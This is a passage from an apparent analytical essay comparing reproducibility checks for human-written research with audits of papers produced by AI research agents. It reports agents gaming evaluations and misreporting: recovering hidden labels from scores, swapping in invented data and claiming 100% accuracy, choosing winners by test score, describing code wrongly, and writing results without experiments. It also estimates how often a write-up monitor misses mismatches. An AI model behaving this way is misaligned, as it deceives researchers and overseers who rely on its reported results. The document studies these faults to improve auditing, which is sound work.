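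CODECHECK relies largely on volunteers, who run an author's code and publish a dated certificate recording which outputs they obtained. The certificate shows that the code worked once for someone else, but it does not assess the quality of the research. Unless a journal or funder requires a certificate, an author who expects a bad result can choose not to request one.

Computer science conferences mostly use artifact evaluation, in which a committee reviews the code and data of accepted papers and awards badges. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) reviews the practice at EuroSys, a large conference on computer systems. Authors there can apply for three badges: one for making their materials permanently available, one for documented code that runs, and one for results that the committee has reproduced.

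About three evaluators examine each submission, most of them graduate students or early-career researchers. They begin with a "kick the tires" phase, which exposes missing instructions or unsuitable hardware while there is still time to fix the problem. The AEA doesn't let its checkers communicate with authors until the report is ready, but EuroSys evaluators can exchange anonymous messages with authors throughout. These exchanges get problems fixed quickly, but they make it harder to know whether a stranger could have run the code from the instructions alone.

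From 2021 to 2025, an average of 58% of accepted papers took part. The committees awarded 161 badges for availability, 136 for working code and 75 for reproduced results. D'Elia and colleagues say that around half of accepted papers count as reproducible, but they also give a figure of about 28%, which is the one the badge totals support. Papers without the badge for reproduced results did not necessarily fail, since many authors never applied for it. Applications fell sharply in 2023, partly because experiments took too long or needed special hardware.

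A paper's authors also propose the list of claims that the evaluators test. Several times, evaluators asked why the materials left out parts of the paper that seemed important, and the committee's chairs could do little except mediate. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that the paper's own reviewers should name the results that the code has to support. They also complain that evaluators have too little time. Evaluators had 60 days in the main round in 2021 but only about 20 by 2025, because the check has to fit between a paper's acceptance and the deadline for its final text.

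| Design | Who runs the code | When | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEA | Students who work for the data editor | After conditional acceptance | The journal holds the paper until the authors repair the package |
| Odum Institute | Staff of an outside archive | After acceptance, before publication | The journal holds the paper |
| cascad | An independent agency | Whenever an author or journal asks | The certificate shows a lower rating |
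| CODECHECK | Usually a volunteer | Before or after publication | The certificate records the outputs obtained |
| EuroSys | A committee of researchers | After acceptance, at the authors' request | The paper appears without the badge |

An alignment lab could seek badges only for the results it trusts, and readers would not know whether a paper without a badge had failed or had never been tested. Much of the field publishes at machine learning venues. D'Elia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these venues had no artifact evaluation, although they had other initiatives, such as a challenge in which participants try to reproduce published papers.

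### The same safeguards when the author is an agent

The AEA's strongest tool is its power to delay a paper that the authors have usually worked on for years. Its latest addition has no such force. In August 2026, Rousseau (2026) told members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that the journals would use Refine, an AI tool that looks for technical mistakes, on papers at or near the revise-and-resubmit stage. Authors must make the changes the data editor requires, but they may ignore any of Refine's suggestions that they do not find useful. That is reasonable for a tool that may raise false alarms, but it also lets authors ignore correct warnings.

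An agent has no career that depends on publication, but the lab that runs it stands to gain, so an effective hold on publication would have to bind the lab. At present a lab can post a report on its own website whenever it likes. It could promise not to announce a method, or use it on a production model, until an outsider had rerun the method.

The August study already placed something like a hold on the agents, which could not get a score until the monitors had approved their code. The lab could extend this rule by admitting a method to the leaderboard only after a separate rerun gave a similar score. This would stop the agents from building on a score that nobody could reproduce, but the lab would still run the check and set the standard for passing it.

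The AEA's process is tolerable for authors because they can repair the faults it finds. Most faults, such as a missing file or an undocumented add-on, are little evidence of whether the finding is true, and a journal that rejected every paper with one would turn away a lot of good work. A research agent could probably fix such faults in minutes if its saved notes and code were good enough to replace an author's memory.

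Letting authors fix mismatches is also riskier when the authors are agents. An author who receives a list of every mismatch can see what would make the check pass. Most economists will use the list to find the mistake, but an agent trained to raise scores might adjust the code until the expected number appears, much as the April agents used their scores to recover hidden labels.

The AEA's practices offer some protection here. Its team keeps every version of the code, requires an explanation for changes to the paper, and reruns the program after substantial repairs. For work by agents, a checker could also set a low limit on the number of rounds and treat any repair that changes a reported result as a new experiment. She should also compare the released files with those she tested. EuroSys evaluators found several times that authors had accidentally deleted important scripts while tidying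 up the final version.

The last safeguard is that somebody other than the author does the checking. For people, the AEA can simply ask whether they worked on the project and whether they have a conflict of interest. Independence is less clear for agents. A new session of the same model did not take part in the research, but it may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way the first session did, and so miss the ambiguity. A different model from the same lab may share fewer blind spots, but the lab still chooses it, writes its instructions and decides what to do with its findings. The all-Claude August study did not meet the AEA's standard, which would require an outside party to choose and run the checking agent.

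The README-only rule transfers more easily. A checking agent should receive only the replication package, without a memory file, the trajectory or access to the research agents' forum. If it can read the trajectory, it can copy a command that the README omits and get the right number from an incomplete package. A checker still needs to read the trajectory to find out whether the research agent cheated or ran the experiment many times and kept the best result, but this should be a different checker, or the same one after the rerun.

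## How often published papers fail these checks

Outside teams have rerun the analyses in enough published social science papers to give a fair idea of how often they reproduce. Most reruns succeed when authors share their data and code. Many older papers can't be rerun because the files are missing.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers 110 papers, 79 from economics and 31 from political science, published in twelve journals in 2022 and 2023. All twelve journals required authors to share data and code, and most had a data editor. The Institute for Replication, which led the project, recruited many of its checkers at "replication games", one-day events where small teams of researchers each check a paper from their own subfield. Most teams chose their paper, usually from a shortlist. Teams spent 13 days on a paper on average,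 although the time varied widely.

The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. They could correct file paths and install missing add-ons without recording a failure. In the other 15%, some code or data was missing, the code did not run, or it gave different results.

The teams also read the code and found errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some authors duplicated observations on a large scale, mislabelled the treatment variable for many observations, or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not all of the errors affected the conclusions. The true share of studies with errors is probably higher, because only about 30% of the packages included the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

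To test robustness, the teams changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant (below the usual 5% threshold), 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction. The rate was lowest, at 45%, when a team measured the outcome differently. Some of these losses matter little, since a trivial change can move an estimate from just inside the threshold to outside it, and the median effect was still 99% of its published size. But teams with more coding experience found less robustness, and Brodeur and colleagues infer that the 72% would probably have been lower if equally skilled teams had checked every paper.

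The 110 papers over-represent studies with public data, and few journals enforce sharing as these twelve do. Brodeur and colleagues therefore warn that their reproducibility rate may be an upper bound.

### Political science before and after its transparency rules

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) covered a longer period with a random sample of 384 quantitative papers from three leading political science journals, eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. They used AI-assisted software to fetch and run the packages. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient (the estimated link between one variable and another) in its main regression tables matched the code's output to the last printed decimal.

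That rule is strict about coefficients but doesn't cover figures, descriptive tables or standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is. The software also compared each printed coefficient with everything the code produced and kept the closest match, so a few matches could be coincidences.

In 2014, all three journals signed a statement from the Data Access and Research Transparency initiative (DA-RT) that committed them to requiring authors to deposit their data in a public archive. Xu and Yang date the change to 2015 for the *American Journal of Political Science* and the *Journal of Politics*, and to 2016 for the *American Political Science Review*. They estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the change (95% confidence interval 22% to 37%) and 79.8% after it (75% to 85%). These intervals are too far apart for sampling error to explain the difference.

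Most of the papers that fell short did so before anyone could run their code:

| Stage | Papers remaining | The 237 successes as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 384 | 61.7% |
| Authors posted a package | 275 | 86.2% |
| Data accessible and code runnable | 251 | 94.4% |
| Every coefficient matched | 237 | |

### One set of reruns, several rates

The 94.4% in the table is the chance that someone who downloads a complete package will get the printed coefficients. The 61.7% is the chance that a reader who picks one of the sampled papers can confirm its coefficients. A journal editor checking whether packages work needs the first figure, but someone deciding how far to rely on the literature needs something closer to the second.

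Between 62% and 96% of the 384 papers report their coefficients correctly. The range is wide because nobody could test 133 of them. The lower bound assumes that none of the 133 would have reproduced, and the upper bound (370 of 384) assumes that all of them would have. The untested papers may not pass at the same 94.4% rate as the tested ones, since authors who prepare their files for strangers may also be more careful in their analysis.

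The 61.7% also depends on how Xu and Yang drew their sample. They used stratified sampling, taking eight papers from each journal in each year. This guarantees that the sample covers every period, but the number of eligible papers a journal published in a year ranged from 27 to 177. A simple count therefore gives too much weight to papers from journals and years with few eligible papers.

Suppose that 2 of 8 sampled papers reproduce in a year with 27 papers, and 7 of 8 in a year with 177. The simple count is 9 of 16, or 56%. To estimate the rate for all 204 papers, each year has to count in proportion to its size:

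weighted rate = (27 × 0.25 + 177 × 0.875) ÷ 204 = 79%

With the same correction, Xu and Yang's overall rate rises from 61.7% to 67.2%. The rates imply that papers published after the change make up about three quarters of the 3,464 eligible papers but only two thirds of the sample. The corrected figure is still an average over a period in which the rate more than doubled, so it is a poor estimate for papers from either 2011 or 2024.

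The choice of denominator would matter even more in an audit of alignment research by agents. Anthropic's August release does not mention the saved code for the study's 1,601 methods. If the company released complete packages for its ten best methods and all ten reran correctly, it could truthfully report a rate of 100%. An auditor could prevent this by sampling from the full list of methods before asking for any files. She might sample the same number from each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, weight the results by the number of methods for each kind, and report the untestable methods separately.

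### Results from other fields

The Center for Open Science's audit of the social and behavioural sciences was part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the audit's reproducibility study, used a stratified random sample of 600 papers from the audit's 62 journals. The researchers looked for each paper's data online and emailed its authors if they could not find it. They obtained authors' data for only 144 papers, or 24%. For another 38, they found the original source, such as a public survey, from which they could try to rebuild the dataset.

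Analysts then tested 143 papers, usually on one main claim. They reproduced 53.6% of the papers precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning that effects differed by up to 15% and p-values (used to judge statistical significance) by up to 0.05. When several teams tested the same claim, Miske and colleagues kept the result closest to the published one, which favours the original papers.

The 73.5% corresponds to 105 papers, so the project verified 17.5% of the 600 in the sample. The lower figure is too harsh as a verdict on the papers, because it counts those with no data as unverified, along with 39 that had data but that the project did not assess.

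Reruns succeeded more often than new studies. Tyner and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of 274 claims, mostly with new data, in SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, and 151 of the claims (55%) held up.

In business research, too, outsiders cannot check everything that runs. In *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) worked with more than 700 reviewers to assess nearly 500 articles published in the journal *Management Science* before and after it began requiring data and code in 2019. When reviewers had the data, hardware and software they needed, they fully or largely reproduced more than 95% of the articles under the new policy. But they lacked at least part of the data for 29% of articles, and the share reproduced across all assessed articles was 68%.

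An audit in finance shows that reruns can fail often even when everyone shares their files. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon and colleagues gave six research questions to 168 teams and reran the teams' code. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *New publication*, they got identical results in only 52% of more than 1,000 tests. Results reproduced more often when the code was simpler and the researchers were better programmers, but reproducibility was unrelated to the researchers' academic standing or to peer reviewers' ratings. The researchers were overconfident about whether their own work would reproduce.

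Pérignon and colleagues found that results at the extremes of the distribution were reproduced less often. This matters for agents' research because a leaderboard selects extreme results. If unusually high scores are harder to reproduce, an audit that samples methods evenly will overestimate the reproducibility of the few that a lab announces.

Older economics papers appear to have done worse than recent ones. Chang and Li titled their 2022 article *Is economics research replicable? Sixty published papers from thirteen journals say "often not"*. Brodeur and colleagues cite it among several studies that found low rates, and suggest that data editors and mandatory packages may partly explain their own higher figure.

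The audits used such different definitions of success that a ranking of fields by these rates would mean little:

| Audit | Sample | What counted as success | Rate among tested work | Rate for whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and political science | 110 papers, 2022–2023 | Published results come out after minor fixes | 85% | Not a random sample |
| Political science | 384 papers, 2010–2025 | Every main-table coefficient matches | 94.4% | 61.7%, or 67.2% weighted |
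| Social and behavioural sciences | 600 papers, 2009–2018 | Effects within 15%, p-values within 0.05 | 73.5% | 17.5% |
| *Management Science* | Nearly 500 articles before and after 2019 | Full or large reproduction | Over 95% under the new policy | 68% |
| Finance | Over 1,000 tests by 168 teams | Exactly the same result | 52% | Every team supplied code |

### Machine learning has mostly indirect evidence

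Most alignment experiments are closer to machine learning than to economics, but machine learning has fewer audits that rerun authors' code. In 2026, AI agents attempted to reproduce papers from ICML, a large conference. In the best-known earlier effort, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to write new code for 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 and succeeded with 162, just under two thirds. Unlike rerunning the authors' code, this tests whether a paper describes its method well enough for a stranger to rebuild it. A paper could fail because its description is poor, even if the authors' own code works.

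*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) covered far more papers but did not run any code. It used language models to check whether 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 documented seven things, including open code, public data, hardware and software versions. The share of experimental papers with both open code and public data rose from 11% to 64%.

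From these figures, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They took two success rates from an earlier study by Gundersen and colleagues, 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data only, and applied them to every year. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had public data only:

estimated rate = (0.64 × 0.86) + (0.27 × 0.33) = 64%

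The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% from five in fifteen. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% rate runs from about 49% to 97%. If the rate were 49%, the estimate for 2024 would be about 40%.

The calculation also assumes that the two rates stayed the same for a decade. In 2014, 13% of papers shared code, and the researchers who did so were probably unusually committed to it. By 2024, 69% did, but many of those researchers may have shared code because others expected it, and their code may be worse. The language models also recorded only what each paper stated, so a paper could count as sharing code even if its link was dead. Xu and Yang found this problem in political science, where some early papers promised packages that could not be downloaded.

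In the 64% estimate, the 9% of papers with private data all count as not reproducible. Excluding them would raise the estimate to about 70%. Coakley and colleagues call their figures approximations, and the increase in sharing is much better established than either the 28% or the 64%.

### What makes reruns fail

Missing data is the most common cause by a wide margin. Xu and Yang's paper-by-paper notes account for all 147 papers that fell short of full reproduction:

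| Cause | Papers |
|---|---|
| Authors posted no package | 109 |
| Restricted or proprietary data | 24 |
| Data missing from the package, or an unreadable file | 6 |
| The checking software could not link the output to the paper's tables | 5 |
| Missing code for a reported model | 1 |
| Old code that the software could only partly repair | 1 |
| The code ran but gave different numbers | 1 |

A promise to share data later does little to fix this. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share data on request. When people asked for the data, they received none for 93% of the papers. The American Economic Association generally doesn't accept such offers, and its policy seems justified.

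Missing code comes second, although authors who withhold either data or code usually withhold both. In the SCORE study, analysts reproduced 77% of papers precisely when they had the authors' data and code, according to WesternU's summary, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*. When they had only the data and had to write new code from the paper's description, the rate was 43%, according to the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones. When they also had to rebuild the dataset, the rate fell to about 11%.

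Software problems are common too, but checkers can often repair them, so they rarely appear in final failure rates. Xu and Yang's software repaired faults in ten studies, half of which lacked an add-on or used outdated commands. Nine of the ten then reproduced in full. Less persistent checkers would have recorded these as failures. Coakley and colleagues cite an older audit in which Collberg and Proebsting could run the code for only 48.3% of the computer science papers they tried. Persistence does not always work. *REFORMS* describes checkers who spent 13 months and dozens of emails on twelve papers and verified seven.

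Mismatched numbers are harder to rank because how often they occur depends on the tolerance. Among SCORE papers with data and code, 23% did not match exactly, but only 9% fell outside the looser limits. Xu and Yang attribute only one failure to a clear conflict between the paper and working code, while almost half of the finance results failed to match exactly. The difference may be partly because journal authors prepare their packages for strangers to use, and because Xu and Yang did not attempt very heavy computations.

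Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of studies, but these rank last among the causes of failed reruns because a rerun usually repeats them. Rewriting the program reveals more than rerunning it. Teams recoded an analysis in other software in 23 cases and found major differences in 3 and minor ones in 10.

The order could be quite different for research agents. Their operators can save every file, so a missing package would usually mean the lab chose not to release it. If labs released everything, missing files and software faults would cause fewer failures, and auditors could spend more time looking for mistakes in the code.

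### Whether the rules caused the improvement

Xu and Yang conclude that reproducibility in political science rose more because journals verified results than because they required files to be deposited. They point to the *American Journal of Political Science*, which began outside verification in 2015 and has the highest reproducibility rate after the change, 84.4%.

Their data are stronger evidence for the deposit rule. The *Journal of Politics* required packages from 2015 but began to rerun them only around 2021, and its rate after the change is 81.2%. The gap of three points is well within sampling error. The *American Political Science Review*, which Xu and Yang say also adopted verification around 2021, reached 73.0%. The *American Journal of Political Science* began requiring deposits in 2012, and 47.0% of its papers from 2010 to 2014 were reproducible, compared with about 20% at the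 other two journals.

Replication packages can disappear over time, which complicates any comparison of old and new papers. Xu and Yang also returned to 67 papers that an earlier project had reproduced, and found that 12 of the packages were no longer publicly available. Using copies from that project, they reproduced all 67. Some of the older papers in their main sample may also have had working packages that later disappeared, which would make the period before the rules look worse than it was.

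The SCORE data separate the two kinds of rule to some extent. Miske and colleagues' manuscript compares papers by their journal's policy:

| Journal's policy | Papers with data available | Tested papers that reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing rule or check | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Must share data | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Must share data and code | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Must share both, and the journal checks | 100.0% | 65.0% |

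Journals with any of these policies did much better than journals with none, but journals that ran checks had no visibly higher rate of precise reproduction than journals that only required sharing. This is weak evidence against checks, because only two of the 62 journals ran them in 2018 and Miske and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

Evidence from economics and business is more favourable to enforcement. Brodeur and colleagues found that the share of papers with a package at the twelve journals they studied rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% by 2021. Where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the increase came within a year. At *Management Science*, only 55% of the packages that authors volunteered before 2019 were reproducible, a co-author reports in the University of Klagenfurt's *New Insights into Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023). Those authors were probably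 among the more careful, so the later rate of over 95% suggests that the requirement improved the quality of packages as well as their number.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS, one of the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. The share of its papers with open code rose by about five percentage points a year both before and after. The share that reported hardware rose by less than one point a year before the checklist and by almost twelve after it. The checklist may have prompted authors to write down details they used to leave out, but it did not noticeably speed up the growth in code sharing.

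The deposit rules probably caused much of the improvement in the social sciences, since a journal that refuses to publish without a package will usually get one. It is less certain how much a rerun adds, because none of these audits randomly assigned which papers would be checked. A venue for alignment research could run that experiment cheaply by requiring packages from everyone, telling a random half of authors that an outsider will rerun theirs before publication, and later auditing both halves in the same way.

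## What audits of papers written by AI agents have found

Missing files prevent more reruns of human-written papers than bugs do, and they are also the main obstacle to rerunning work by AI agents. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to audit 188 research projects by agents but had to exclude 92. They excluded 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, 10 because there was no source code, and 3 because there was no report.

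All 188 came from AutoSOTA, an automated system that searches for improvements to leading AI models. Shen and colleagues found no other system that publishes agents' reports with their code on this scale. Their figures may therefore describe AutoSOTA better than they describe agents in general.

They treat the 92 excluded projects as unverifiable rather than wrong, and their other figures cover only the remaining 96. Some of the missing files may not be the agents' fault. The reports describe improvements to existing methods, so a file could already have been missing from the human-written code that an agent started with.

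### How the audit tests a claim

Shen and colleagues built a checking agent called ReAgent, which reads the code first and runs it afterwards:

1. ReAgent lists the claims in the report, with the method, dataset, settings and reported number for each.
2. It reads the README, the configuration files and the main scripts, then the parts of the code that bear on each claim.
3. It links each claim to the code that should support it and looks for mismatches.
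4. For each claim about a result, it plans a run and sets out what output to expect and when to stop.
5. A second agent installs the software, fetches the data and runs the experiment. It may correct a file path, but it may not change the method.
6. ReAgent saves the commands, settings and output behind each result, and labels the claim "matched", "mismatched", "blocked" or "not reproduced".

The "blocked" label prevents some unfair verdicts. In one case, ReAgent could run only the final evaluation, because the model file needed for the earlier stages was a web page saved under the model's name. ReAgent got an image-quality score of 30.66, while the report gave 32.24, a gap that could look like exaggeration without the label.

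To measure ReAgent's accuracy, the researchers needed to know which projects had faults. Three Claude models suggested possible mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers checked every suggestion. They also rechecked projects where the models had found nothing. For the reruns, they read the agents' records and repeated some experiments by hand.

### Mismatches between reports and code

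Of the 96 projects, 28 (29%) had at least one fault that a reader could find without running the code. Some had more than one:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| The code differs substantially from the described method | 10 |
| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| The code omits the reported settings or fixes them at arbitrary values | 4 |
| The described method is missing from the code | 4 |
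| A part of the method exists in the code but never runs | 1 |
| Someone typed the reported numbers into the code | 1 |
| The code uses invented data, or a small subset, in place of the stated dataset | 0 |
| Other faults, such as undocumented settings | 6 |

In one project, the agent reported that a particular technique cut the error in estimates of a treatment's effect from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but its code used a different technique. The improvement may be real, but a reader who adopted the reported technique would be using one the agent had not tested.

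Leakage is worse because it can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If some of the 1,000 test prompts in the invented deception study were also in the training data, the deception score could fall to 15% on every rerun even though the model was no more honest with new prompts.

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to change their code to improve performance and then fail to update the report. This is plausible, but a count of mismatches in finished projects can't show how they arose.

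The reruns confirmed the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 projects, and 8 of those 33 (24%) had a mismatch between report and code. Of the other 63 projects, 20 (32%) had such a mismatch. With so few projects, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a successful rerun was little evidence that the report described the code correctly.

ReAgent ran experiments to completion in 73 projects, so at least 40 ran without confirming the reported numbers. The audit does not report how far off these results were. Some of the runs may have been partial, as in the image-quality example. The main causes of failure were practical, such as missing data and broken evaluation code, so the audit does not show that two thirds of the agents' results were false.

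### How well three methods detected the mismatches

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with an auditing method they adapted from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). All three used the same language model, GPT-5.4. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Faulty projects detected (of 28) | False alarms (of 68 sound projects) | Correct verdicts on whether the numbers reproduce (of 96) |
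|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 87 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 76 |
| Adapted method of Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 | Does not run code |

The adapted method found every faulty project because it flagged almost all projects. Codex judged the code correctly in 40 of 96 projects, whereas passing every project unchecked would have been correct in 68. ReAgent did much better, but 16 of its 39 flags were wrong, so someone would have to review each one before acting on it.

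Codex sometimes failed on the reruns because it took shortcuts. One report claimed to improve a detection score from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version of the experiment to save computing time and concluded that the improvement was unverifiable. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got 99.42.

The comparison is probably biased in ReAgent's favour. The same researchers designed the tool, chose the fault categories and labelled the projects, and the adapted method was originally meant to find other faults. The labels may also be incomplete. If the Claude models and the researchers all overlooked a mismatch, finding it would count as a false alarm.

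### Faults that only the logs reveal

In their original test, Luo and colleagues examined whether an auditor needs more than the finished paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research project from idea to manuscript. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. The researchers invented the task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training.

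They first looked for four faults in how the systems worked:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick 4 of 20 benchmarks. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it could not.
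- **Leaking test data.** The researchers deliberately corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data in training. But in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with a subset or with data it had made up, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Its papers did not always disclose the switch.
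- **Reporting the more flattering metric.** Neither system did this on purpose, as far as the researchers could tell. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which of two metrics the instructions mentioned first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used a metric of its own instead.
- **Picking the winner by its test score.** The researchers showed each system five experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

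The last fault has the same effect as reporting the luckiest of 150 deception scores.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of the whole project. Each cell gives the share of faulty projects it caught, followed by the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged:

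| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Flattering metric | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Winner picked by test score | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. A newer model would probably do better with the full record, but no reader can detect an unreported experiment from the paper alone.

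The 74% may not carry over to real audits. The researchers had to insert some of the faults themselves, including the leaks, by editing the code and altering the logs to match, and real faults may be less tidy. The published figures also combine logs and code, so they don't show how much each helps.

Execution logs may help checkers detect some faults more than others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a test in which automated checkers with these logs caught nearly all the failed runs that researchers had planted, but fewer of the inconsistencies between paper and code.

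### How many systems release what an auditor needs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper by an AI agent. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 working systems for automated research. They found that 83% already release code, but only 38% release random seeds or execution traces (records of what happened during a run).

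A seed helps a checker repeat a run, while a trace can also show which runs the agent discarded. The survey counts systems that release either one, so the share that releases traces could be well below 38%. It also rates whole systems, and a system that publishes its own code may still omit files an auditor needs for a particular paper, as many AutoSOTA projects did.

These release rates are among the survey's more reliable results, because its two coders agreed on them more often than on subjects such as how autonomous a system was. But the sample is small, and five of the 24 systems come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry.

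Ding and colleagues also looked for outside checks on the results that systems feed back into their own work. Nine of the 24 systems run in such a closed loop. Only one of the nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### What reviewers find in the manuscript alone

Many reviewers will see only the manuscript. In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), six automated systems wrote papers from short specifications of eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers. The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were excluded because they were under three pages long. Automated reviewers read the other 37 and accepted 10.

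Human researchers then reviewed those ten papers, with three reviewers per paper, knowing that AI systems had written them. In 59% of the reviews, they reported fabricated or unsupported claims. This could mean that all three reviewers objected to each of six papers, or that at least one reviewer objected to each of the ten.

Nobody reran the experiments, so the 59% measures what readers suspected, and they may have missed a lot. For example, one of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes text but does not run experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. But reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its accepted papers, the lowest rate of any system. Some of its papers may have contained few results, since two of the eight source papers argue a position, but the low rate is still more likely to come from convincing writing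 than from sound evidence.

The automated reviewers' overall ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.29). With ten papers, that is indistinguishable from no correlation. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated review may be good enough for a first filter but can't replace expert judgement.

Most of the systems used older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so 59% is a poor estimate for papers by current agents. Scientific American mentions similar faults in papers by The AI Scientist, including invented references and duplicated figures.

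### Comparison with human-written papers

Agents and people share several faults. Both leave out data that a checker needs, and both publish code that doesn't match the paper. Brodeur and colleagues found economists and political scientists whose code used a different statistical model from the one in their article, much like the agent that credited the wrong technique. Picking a winner by its test score resembles p-hacking by human researchers, who try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

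Other faults seem more distinctive of AI agents. People who fabricate results have to decide to do it, whereas CycleResearcher can write a results section without an experiment as part of its normal operation. A careful person would also be unlikely to choose benchmarks because they came first on a list, or to replace the assigned dataset with an invented one and forget to say so. However, none of these audits measured how often people do such things, so the faults may be less distinctive than they seem.

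The rates are even harder to compare. Reruns confirmed the numbers in 34% of the auditable AutoSOTA projects and 85% of the economics and political science papers that Brodeur and colleagues checked. But the human authors had to meet their journals' rules on sharing data and code, and the AutoSOTA projects involve machine learning experiments, which can need large model files and a lot of computing time. These differences could explain the gap even if agents and people are equally careful.

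About a quarter of the papers Brodeur and colleagues examined had coding errors, and 29% of the AutoSOTA projects had mismatches or related faults. The similarity between these rates can mislead because the two teams counted different things. For example, accidentally duplicating half the data in an economics study is a coding error, but Shen and colleagues' categories would not necessarily include it.

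Other evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly 40% of them, compared with 29% for AutoSOTA. However, an agent's concern is not a confirmed error, and ReAgent's record shows that many such concerns can be false alarms. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories found their research was more rigorous than humans' but contained far fewer new concepts.

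In a fair comparison, the same auditors would check papers by people and by agents on similar problems, with the same kinds of files for each paper and no indication of who wrote it. Machine learning would be a good field to try this in, since most papers at its leading conferences now come with code.

### How much of this concerns alignment

Very little of this evidence concerns alignment research. AutoSOTA's agents tried to improve AI models' performance, and Luo and colleagues used a puzzle about coloured shapes. One of the eight source papers in *MLReplicate* is about AI safety, but it is a position paper arguing that the field should prioritise the future of work.

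*Mirror* is an automated journal of AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to the journal's description of itself, quoted by The Living Library, language models carry out and write all of its research. Its papers are also intended to become training data for future AI systems that do interpretability, safety and alignment research. If they do, a false finding could influence later research even if no human read it. The quoted description does not mention any rerun or audit of the papers.

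The AutoSOTA results are still relevant to studies like Anthropic's, because both sets of agents were trying to raise benchmark scores by changing code. The kinds of fault probably carry over better than the rates. Anthropic's 2.4% rate of confirmed cheating can't be compared with the 29% for AutoSOTA, because an agent can describe its code wrongly without trying to cheat.

ReAgent's record offers a rough guide to how much the August study's write-up monitor may have missed. ReAgent similarly compares text with code, and it missed 5 of 28 faulty projects, or 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 36%). Anthropic's monitor may do better because it read short write-ups in a fixed format. But if it also missed 18%, and an agent could resubmit a rejected write-up without fixing the mismatch, the chance of approval within three tries would be about 45%, assuming the reviews were independent.

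## What a successful rerun proves and what it misses

In the AutoSOTA audit, 8 of the 33 projects whose numbers reproduced still had code that did not match the report. A rerun can succeed on a paper with a serious fault, so its value depends on what the checker tested. A full check of an experimental result has to answer five questions:

1. Does the code run?
2. Do the numbers match the published ones?
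3. Does the code carry out the method that the paper describes?
4. Does the result hold with new random seeds and new data?
5. Does the measure capture the property that the authors claim to have improved?

Journals' checks before publication mostly deal with running the code and matching the numbers.

### Running the code and matching the numbers

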